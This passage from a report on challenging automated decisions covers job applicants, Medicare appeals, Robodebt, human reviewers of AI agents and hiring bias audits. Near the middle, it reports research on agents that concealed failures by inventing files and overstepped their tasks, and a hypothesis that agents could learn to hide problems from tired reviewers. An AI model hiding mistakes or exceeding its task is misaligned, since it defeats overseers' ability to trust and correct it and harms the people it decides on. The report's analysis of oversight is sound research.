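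Even an accurate explanation can distract people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Volunteers who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who couldn't, apparently because they had too much information to take in. But applicants know more about their own lives than the volunteers knew about the apartments, so the result may be a poor guide to how well applicants would spot mistakes.

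A specific explanation that followed the Dutch draft would list the data that counted in Joan's case, including a part-time job that ended in 2019. She would see the mistake immediately, without needing to understand the ranking model.

Much depends on which details the haulage firm gives her. Each of these statements about Joan's application could be true:

- If your part-time job had ended in 2023, you would have ranked 14th.
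- If your authenticity score had been higher, you would have had an interview.
- If you had had several more years of experience, you would have had an interview.

Only the first leads Joan directly to the error. The second might make her suspicious, and the third would probably persude her that the rejection was fair. A firm could choose the third in good faith, because it seems more natural to tell an applicant about experience than about a date in a database. Joan therefore needs the data as well as the reasons. The Dutch draft calls for both, but an employer in a hurry may send only a sentence about experience.

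She would also have to ask for human intervention. In a survey the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five of the 1,480 Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to it in automated decisions.

### How many appeal and how many win

The United States has unusually good figures on appeals because of Medicare, its public health insurance for older and disabled people. More than half of those eligible get their coverage through private Medicare Advantage plans, which often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment. If the insurer refuses, it must tell the patient and explain how to appeal.

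KFF, a US health policy research group, found that Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures show how people respond to a clear refusal that comes with instructions for challenging it, but not which denials involved software.

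It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials were wrong. The table shows why the figures can't support this.

| Out of every 1,000 denials | Number |
|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 |
| Never appealed | 885 |

Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were mistakes could be anywhere from 9%, if all 885 denials that nobody appealed were correct, to 98%, if all 885 were mistakes. We can't use the appeals to narrow that range, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. They are more likely to have a strong case, an energetic doctor or a relative with time for paperwork.

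Insurers sometimes overturn a denial because the doctor's appeal includes a test result that was missing from the original request. In those cases, the first refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had.

A random sample gives a better estimate of how many denials are wrong. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Doctors and coding experts checked the files and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, far below 81%. If the same rate held in 2024, 130 of every 1,000 denials were wrong and appeals corrected at most 93 of them, leaving at least 37 patients without approval for a treatment they were entitled to. This is only a rough calculation because the two figures come from different years.

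Families who sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 objected to nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that it had an error rate of over 90%, because patients who appealed got more than 90% of the denials reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, the appeals can't establish the overall error rate, because they show almost nothing about the other 99.8% of patients. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions.

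The low number of appeals is still a serious problem. Even an insurer that loses four appeals in five saves money on the nine in ten denials that nobody challenges, which weakens its incentive to change how it decides. Telling people about a decision and their right to appeal, which Medicare already requires, doesn't lead most of them to appeal.

### Two mass errors by governments

Michigan and Australia both had to repay large numbers of people after software wrongly flagged them as owing money. Ordinary appeals did not stop the error quickly in either place.

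Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an old address or an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply, MiDAS could treat that as an admission of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

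A federal lawsuit, state auditors and journalists pressured the agency, which stopped the fully automated decisions in 2015 and later reviewed them. It found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong. Because the agency reviewed all the cases, not only those that people had challenged, this is a true error rate, unlike the success rate of Medicare appeals. The agency refunded about $21 million. The state agreed to a further $20 million settlement in 2022, and a judge approved it in 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

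Under Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, the government wrongly assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the rest of the year. The government would calculate an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing, and then demand repayment of benefits the person had been entitled to.

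People who received these demands knew about the debt, and some appealed and won. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears such appeals, repeatedly ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal the rulings or change the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants and their lawyers couldn't rely on them. The scheme ran for more than two more years, until the government conceded a test case brought by a claimant named Deanna Amato in November 2019.

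In 2020, the government announced refunds of A$721 million to about 373,000 people. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in a class action, and another A$475 million in 2025. Carney had identified the legal error in early 2017, but each successful appeal cancelled only one person's debt. An employer could similarly apologise to Joan, correct her date and invite her to an interview, but leave the CV reader running.

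### Suing the supplier of the software

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at US companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and every company turned him down. Mobley is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday itself in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. No employer had told him how the software treated his applications. But he had seen Workday's name on the application pages, and the speed of some rejections made him suspicious. One arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

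Workday replied that it wasn't his employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to continue. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, if they had handed their traditional job of rejecting applicants to its software. A supplier of embedded software therefore can't escape a case just by saying that its customers made the decisions. An applicant can also bring one case about a tool that hundreds of employers use, where separate claims might each be too small to be worth bringing.

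In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other people aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020. Under US age discrimination law, people have to opt in to such a case, so they need to hear about it. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. She rejected the objection, writing that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Two months later, she extended the group to people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a product that Workday had bought, and ordered the company to list the customers that had switched on its AI features.

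The court was therefore arranging to tell applicants about software that their prospective employers hadn't mentioned. It could also make Workday disclose which employers had used the features, which no rejected applicant could have found out alone. But this kind of notice arrives years after the rejection, and it tells people that they can join a lawsuit without explaining why a particular employer turned them down. The court also didn't decide in these rulings whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies.

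Joan couldn't use this route to correct her date unless she could show that the CV reader made such errors more often for one group, because the error itself has nothing to do with her age, race or health. If the CV reader tended to misread part-time work, for example, it might harm more women than men. She would need data on many applicants, which only the supplier and its customers have.

### Which steps require knowing about the machine

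Joan could take some steps towards a correction without knowing that software was involved, but for others she would at least have to suspect it.

| Step | Does she need to know about the software? | What happens in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the result | No | She gets a rejection email |
| Using an ordinary appeal | No | The firm doesn't offer one |
| Asking for a copy of her data | No | She would find the wrong date, but has no reason to ask |
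| Asking how an automated system decided | She must at least suspect it | She suspects nothing |
| Demanding human review of an automated decision | Yes | She doesn't know that she has this right |
| Suing the supplier | Yes, and she must know which supplier | She has never heard of supplier B |
| Joining someone else's case | No, but somebody has to discover the software first | Nobody has |

Patients can win a Medicare appeal without knowing whether a doctor or a program refused their treatment, because they only have to show that the refusal was wrong. Australians could dispute a debt by producing their payslips, although knowing how the government had calculated it would have made this much easier. Insurance and public benefits usually come with a way to appeal, whether a person or a program made the decision. The bigger obstacles in these fields are that few people appeal and that one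 person's success may not help anyone else.

Job applicants rarely have such a route. Private employers generally don't have to reconsider a rejection or explain it, so the only rights an applicant can use may be those that cover automated decisions. Those rights depend most on knowing that software was used, so a missing notice does more harm in hiring than in health insurance.

Employers could avoid part of this problem by asking for corrections before anyone makes a decision. Some application forms already ask people to confirm the details that software has copied from their CVs. If the haulage firm had done this, Joan could have changed 2019 to 2023 before supplier B's agents received the date. She wouldn't have needed a lawyer or an explanation of the ranking, or even to know that an agent had read her CV. But she could have corrected only what the form showed her, which wouldn't have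 included an authenticity score because none existed yet.

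## Do staff who review an agent's work catch its mistakes?

Reviewers catch some mistakes but miss many that look plausible, and an institution can't tell how many they miss unless it tests the reviewers. This matters because the law mostly relies on an employee to protect people like Joan Pereira, who don't know that an agent is involved.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also help them "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. These requirements start to apply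 to recruitment systems in December 2027.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, which the Act does not require before an employer rejects a job application. Some policing and border work is exempt.

Most of these duties fall on the provider. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that a deployer must assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority, but they find no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures the provider designed. This is debatable, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe those measures. Their stronger criticism is that Article 14 assumes a person can follow the system's behaviour as it happens and can halt or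 reverse it, which is often untrue of agents.

The Dutch data protection authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), explains when a person's part in a decision is real enough that the decision no longer counts as solely automated under the GDPR. The authority says reviewers should know enough to make the decision without the algorithm and should understand in general how it reaches its results. If no one person knows both the subject and the software, it suggests a team. Reviewers also need enough time, though the authority sets no minimum because cases differ.

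Reviewers must be free to overrule the algorithm in practice as well as formally. In one of the authority's examples, a manager gets an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the system.

The authority also asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm. The final version of July 2025 still requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This requirement would help Joan most, because a recruiter could find the error only by comparing the data fields with her CV, which supplier B's agents never received.

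Institutions can report that they have human review without knowing whether it has any effect. In 2025, the Dutch tax office told the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about more than 100 tools it uses to pick out cases for extra attention. According to the authority's *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the office reported human intervention for over three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%, and didn't know whether there was any for a few others. The authority told the office to assess whether the intervention was meaningful.

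### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it contradicts what one knows or observes. A related effect, anchoring, biases people's judgments towards whatever they see first. A recruiter who sees a low authenticity score before reading an application will probably read it with suspicion.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this for hiring decisions in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with recommendations from a simulated AI. People who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured that race too, up to 90% of the time. The candidates were similarly qualified, so following the AI didn't require rejecting a plainly better applicant. The experiment therefore shows how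 strongly recommendations can influence close decisions, which are common in hiring.

Training people to be critical of AI may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 85%. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Still, the result gives little support to the hope behind the AI Act that awareness will protect reviewers.

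Experience seems to help more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with help from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested grade was wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
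| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. A hospital that judged its radiologists only on those scans would have missed that one group resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as another. Even the most experienced group, which had only five radiologists, went wrong on over half of the scans with a wrong suggestion.

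People can also trust an algorithm too little. The Dutch authority warns of "algorithmic aversion", in which reviewers reject the output of a system that is more accurate than they are. A recruiter who often overrules the agent's ranking isn't necessarily a good reviewer, because they may be replacing the agent's mistakes with their own.

### Review in name only

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) made the first full case against relying on staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green surveyed 41 policies, some of which restricted decisions made without a human, while some required that staff be able to overrule the algorithm and others required human involvement to be meaningful. He compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect.

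Green thinks such a policy can be worse than useless. It makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt because a person is supposedly there to catch its errors, and that person then takes the blame for them. Green would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works before the agency uses it. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

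Green wrote about algorithms that advise officials, before agents were common. Later work has applied the objection to particular laws and to agents. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a system's design and the reviewer's working conditions both cause automation bias, and that the Act doesn't adequately address these causes because it focuses on providers. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. A supplier might claim that one line of warning text above the ranking meets that duty.

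The US health insurer Cigna is the best-known example of what Green feared, though it is a private company. In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organisation ProPublica that a Cigna system called PxDx checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was one Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the refusal. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

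Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the check took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

These are fair points, but a patient can still be billed for a test that the insurer refuses to cover. Many US states require a doctor to be involved in refusing a claim on medical grounds, because a doctor might see a reason for the test that isn't on the list. A doctor can't find such a reason in 1.2 seconds. The signature added nothing if the list was good enough to use alone, and otherwise it made the refusals look more careful than they were.

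### People who know an agent is at work

Cigna's doctors had one code match to approve per claim, whereas an agent's reviewer may have to follow a plan, several actions and the agent's stated reasons. Mitchell and colleagues expect reviewers to get worse the longer they do the job. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. They add "approval fatigue", in which people who are constantly asked for permission stop paying attention to what they approve.

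Their position paper contains no new experiment. It draws on research about overreliance on automation, developers' accounts of tedium, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have weaker brain connectivity. The essay study is a poor guide to reviewing because writing a text and checking one are different tasks. The argument that reviewers lack practice is more convincing, since a reviewer who sees a serious error twice a year has few chances to learn to recognize one.

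Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that users judge a search engine's results themselves, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. But they give less weight to the benefit of better agents. If an agent's errors fell from one in 100 cases to one in 10,000, the people affected would be better off even if its reviewers became much less alert.

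There is now some direct evidence from software developers, who understand agents better than most and can read what they produce. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning while it worked. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." The developers relied instead on four shortcuts when they checked the result:

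- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes the check where the reviewer is least likely to notice an error. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit".

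Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard these shortcuts as laziness. The developers they studied gave agents small tasks, which made constant watching less necessary, and some were much stricter about code that other systems depended on. The sample is narrow, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Samir Passi co-wrote this study, the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the three aren't independent support for one another.

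For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. About 21% said they approved requests by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to finish a job said, "I'm not going to read anything." The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

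Low scrutiny does not always mean bad judgement. About 77% of the respondents looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests, but most of those requests may deserve approval. They describe a more informative experiment, in which Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task.

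Developers are more likely than recruiters or claims handlers to find out about a mistake they missed. If a developer doesn't read the agent's reasoning and the code is wrong, a test may fail or a user may complain. When the haulage firm wrongly rejects Joan, there is no failed test or complaint to reveal the mistake.

### How many people it would take

Suppose an insurer's agents handle 10,000 cases a day, with eight steps in each, and a person spends 30 seconds checking each step. That makes 80,000 checks, or about 667 hours of review a day. The insurer would need about 83 reviewers, each working eight hours without a break.

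Spending 30 seconds on each step could still be worthwhile, because the insurer would need more than 300 people without agents if each case took an employee 15 minutes. But 30 seconds is barely enough to open a document and compare it with what the agent wrote. At two minutes a step, the insurer would need 333 reviewers, which is more people than it would need to do the work by hand. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of having an autonomous agent. Four people could approve all 80,000 steps in a day if they worked at the pace of Cigna's doctors.

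Small deployers don't have this excuse. Joan's firm had 212 applicants and five agents, so there were at most 1,060 steps to check. At 30 seconds each, a recruiter could have checked them all in just under nine hours, but nobody knew there were five agents to check.

An institution could reduce the load by asking for human approval only at the most important steps. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with letting the agent finish a logical unit of work so that a reviewer can judge related actions together. Approval at key steps works well for actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as deleting a file or paying out a large claim, but less well when a small early error causes a serious one later. At the haulage firm, the obvious step to require approval for would be the ranking, and by then Joan's wrong date would look correct to the reviewer.

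### Samples and flagged cases

Reviewing a small random sample of cases, often suggested as an alternative to checking everything, would miss most errors. Suppose that 100 of the insurer's 10,000 daily cases contain a harmful error, and that two reviewers could check every step of 200 randomly chosen cases a day. On average, their sample would include two of the 100 errors, so even if they caught both, 98 people would still get a wrong decision that day.

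Sampling is much better at finding faults that recur. Over 20 working days, the same two reviewers would see about 40 errors. If many came from the agent that reads documents, the insurer could fix that agent and search old cases for the same fault, which would help people whose cases nobody had sampled. A rare fault that affected only two cases a day would take longer to find, because it would appear in the sample about once every 25 working days, and a reviewer who was tired could miss it then.

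Another way to save time is to review only the cases that the agent flags as doubtful. This uses reviewers where they are most likely to help, provided the agent can recognise its own mistakes. Suppose it flags 500 cases a day, and these include 60 of the 100 errors. Four or five reviewers could check them all. They would find errors in 12% of the cases they opened, so the flags would seem to work well, but they would miss the other 40 errors among the 9,500 cases that nobody opened.

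Joan's case would probably be among those 9,500, because an agent flags the cases it is uncertain about and not its confident mistakes. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about 10% of the time, and said that it sounded very confident even when it was wrong.

Some systems rely on the person affected to flag mistakes. Microsoft's customer service agent passes a case to a human if the customer is dissatisfied, so a wrong answer that the customer believes can go unreviewed.

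A flag can also prejudice the reviewer against the person. The claims-checking agent at the haulage firm in effect flagged Joan by giving her a low authenticity score. If the firm had sent every such applicant to a recruiter, the recruiter would have looked at her application already suspecting her of lying. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" influences the judgement of whoever sees it first. A neutral message that two dates didn't match, shown beside her CV, would have given her a much better chance.

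A further risk arises if the provider trains the agent on its reviewers' behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if quick approvals count as success, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries and to hide problems where reviewers seldom look. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by inventing files. That research supports the fear that agents can hide mistakes, but it is still a hypothesis that tired reviewers teach them to do so.

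To address the flagging problem, the Dutch authority suggests adding random unflagged cases to the reviewers' pile. If the insurer added 200 of these a day, reviewers would see about 17 of the missed errors in 20 working days. They would do better still if they couldn't tell which cases the agent had flagged. The authority also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before seeing the algorithm's answer. A recruiter could pick 20 people from the original applications and then compare that list with the agents' shortlist.

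Institutions can also test reviewers by planting false outputs and checking whether they notice. The Dutch authority's draft recommends this, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for agents. If an employer planted 50 wrong dates in a month and its recruiters caught 15, it would know the recruiters had missed 70%. It could then give them more time, or show them the CV next to the extracted fields, and repeat the test.

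An employer that tests reviewers by planting errors must remove those errors before they affect a real applicant. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. And a test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error the employer thought to plant. An employer that planted false qualifications but no wrong dates could conclude that its reviewers were excellent and still reject Joan because of a wrong date.

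## Do audits find what the people affected cannot see?

Audits can reveal patterns that no applicant could notice alone, such as a tool passing fewer women than men, but the auditor needs data on everyone the tool assessed. Auditors of hiring tools often lack some of that data. Most also look only for bias between groups, not for individual errors like the wrong date in Joan Pereira's case.

### How a bias audit works

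In a bias audit, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. An employer may be able to justify a test with a lower ratio, and a higher ratio doesn't prove that a tool is fair.

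The ratio is unreliable when the numbers are small. Suppose the 212 applicants to Joan's haulage firm were 120 men and 92 women, and the agents shortlisted 13 men and 7 women. The women's impact ratio would be 0.70. If the CV reader had got Joan's date right, she would have ranked 14th and pushed the person in 20th place off the list. If that person was a man, the ratio would have risen to 0.87. Auditors therefore also check whether a gap could be due to chance, and a gap of this size easily could be.

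New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, uses a different measure for tools that score people instead of selecting them. The auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. Joan ranked 58th of 212, so the auditor would count her as a success even though the firm rejected her. Two groups can have equal shares of people above the median but very different shares in the top 20. The law also covers only race and sex, so an auditor wouldn't have to look for an age limit like the one iTutorGroup's software allegedly applied.

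### Pooling many employers' data

NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lets New York employers that use the same tool share one audit, as long as each gives the auditor any past data of its own. Sharing solves the problem of small samples, but it can hide what happens at one employer, such as the haulage firm in this invented example, which shares an audit with nine others.

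| | Men passed | Women passed | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulage firm | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Nine other employers | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| All ten together | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

The haulage firm could publish the 0.96 and comply with the law.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a supplier whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all the employers, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled the data across employers in the same way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

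Bommasani and colleagues looked at each job separately. In about 11% of the jobs with enough data, the software recommended Black applicants at less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group, and chance was unlikely to explain the gap. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those jobs. If the software had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. These job-level figures are more relevant legally than the combined ones, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They don't prove that any employer broke the law, and the researchers had no independent measure of who would have been good at the work.

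### Leaving out people of unknown race

Many applicants don't state their race. New York's auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and publish how many they left out, as Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023) explains. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that auditors are not allowed to infer race from other information.

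Leaving out applicants who gave no race can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose a tool passes 100 of 200 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants gave no race. If all 100 were Black and the tool rejected every one, it passed 45 of 200 Black applicants, and the ratio is 0.45. If the missing applicants instead have the same racial mix as the others, about 33 are Black, and if the tool rejected all 33, the ratio is 0.68.

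Gerchick and colleagues did both calculations for the audits they collected under the New York law. Under the first assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, and under the second, 28%. These are worst cases, and the true ratios may be fine. But an auditor who reports an impact ratio of 0.90 and leaves out a quarter of the applicants hasn't ruled out a serious problem. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish this range and the selection rate among people of unknown race, which might narrow the range.

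Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on only a few people is unreliable. This exclusion often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

### What the New York audits contained

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick and colleagues, covers all 116 audits they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. The audits came from 44 reports, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found that 96% of the individual ratios in 13 earlier reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each report contains many ratios, and an audit counts toward the 53% if even one of its ratios is low. The low ratios appeared when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and never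 when they compared men with women overall.

A low ratio has no automatic consequence, because the law doesn't set a pass mark or require the employer to change anything.

The data behind the ratios were often poor. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for a large majority. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, but the quality of the test data varied widely. One auditor used a random number generator to create scores for fake applicants, which should give roughly equal results for every group however the tool treats real applicants.

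Readers of the audits couldn't check several basic facts. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job for 62% of the audits, or the date when the employer first used the tool for 86%, although the law requires employers to disclose that date. They often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers posted audits of tools from HireVue, a supplier of hiring assessments, that seem to share some results. The shared results may come from legitimately pooled data, but the audits don't make that clear. The audits also typically left out how much access the auditor had to the tool.

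Some companies still made sweeping claims. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Auditors themselves have complained about the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, write that it doesn't specify where or when the data must come from, and that some published audits seem to use data from outside New York. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits. They also warn that auditors have to rely on the data the client supplies. To deter clients from supplying misleading data, they suggest that regulators rerun a small share of audits in depth, with access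 to the system itself. This seems like an improvement that would take regulators little work, since clients wouldn't know in advance which audits would be rerun.

### Who can measure bias when suppliers' parts are combined?

The law requires an audit of "the tool", but Joan's firm used five agents from two suppliers. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that a CV reader, a ranking algorithm and an employer's cut-off can discriminate in combination even if each seems unbiased on its own.

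Their paper reviews research and regulations but contains no experiment, so I use a hypothetical example to show how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs, and half of the women but only a tenth of the men have had a part-time job. The CV reader gets the dates of that job wrong for half of the applicants who have had one, and the authenticity check then removes those 250 women and 50 men. The ranking agent picks 10% of the remaining applicants without bias, so it selects 75 women and 95 men. The women's impact ratio is 0.79.

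An auditor who tested the ranking agent on correct data would calculate an impact ratio of 1. The CV reader selects nobody, so it has no selection rate and no impact ratio. An auditor could find the problem by comparing the CV reader's mistakes for women and men, but under New York's law an employer would have no reason to commission that test.

Sharma and Molamohammadi find that no company in such a chain has all the information an audit needs. Suppliers see little of how employers use their software, employers usually can't inspect that software, and job sites may hold applicant data the audit needs without having to share it. At the haulage firm, an auditor would need records from both suppliers, and the firm may be the only one with a record of applicants' sex.

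Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. This seems too pessimistic. If both suppliers and the firm gave an auditor their records, the auditor could run the same CVs through each agent separately and then through all of them together. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend this kind of test themselves. The harder problem is that nobody has to cooperate. Even after an auditor finds discrimination, the employer with the legal duty to fix it may be unable to change the supplier's software.

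In housing, one company's score already feeds into another's. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes a lawsuit by Massachusetts rental applicants against SafeRent, whose software scores prospective tenants partly on their credit history. The plaintiffs alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely to have low credit scores for historical reasons, and that SafeRent's score carried this disadvantage over to housing, even for people whose housing vouchers guaranteed part of the rent. SafeRent agreed to a $2.28 million settlement and to change how it scores voucher holders. The paper calls bias that passes from one score to another "cascading" and finds that investigators lack good methods for measuring it.

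### An audit with five years of records

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for local employers. Its staff turn an employer's requirements into search terms, run them on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process, from the employer's request to the handover of the shortlist, using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022 that each link one candidate to one vacancy. TalentClue is a search tool that people operate, not an agent, but the audit shows what an auditor can do with records from more than one step.

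Overall, the agency seemed to treat men and women equally. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The results looked different when Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by pay and hours.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
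| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

There was no significant gap for jobs paying less than €15,000, which are mostly part-time or badly paid. Women did worse than men in the jobs that more people would want.

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but the agency's data contained almost none. An ordinary bias audit would miss this, because an auditor can't calculate a selection rate for people who never appear in the data. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that someone may have removed older people's records before the audit.

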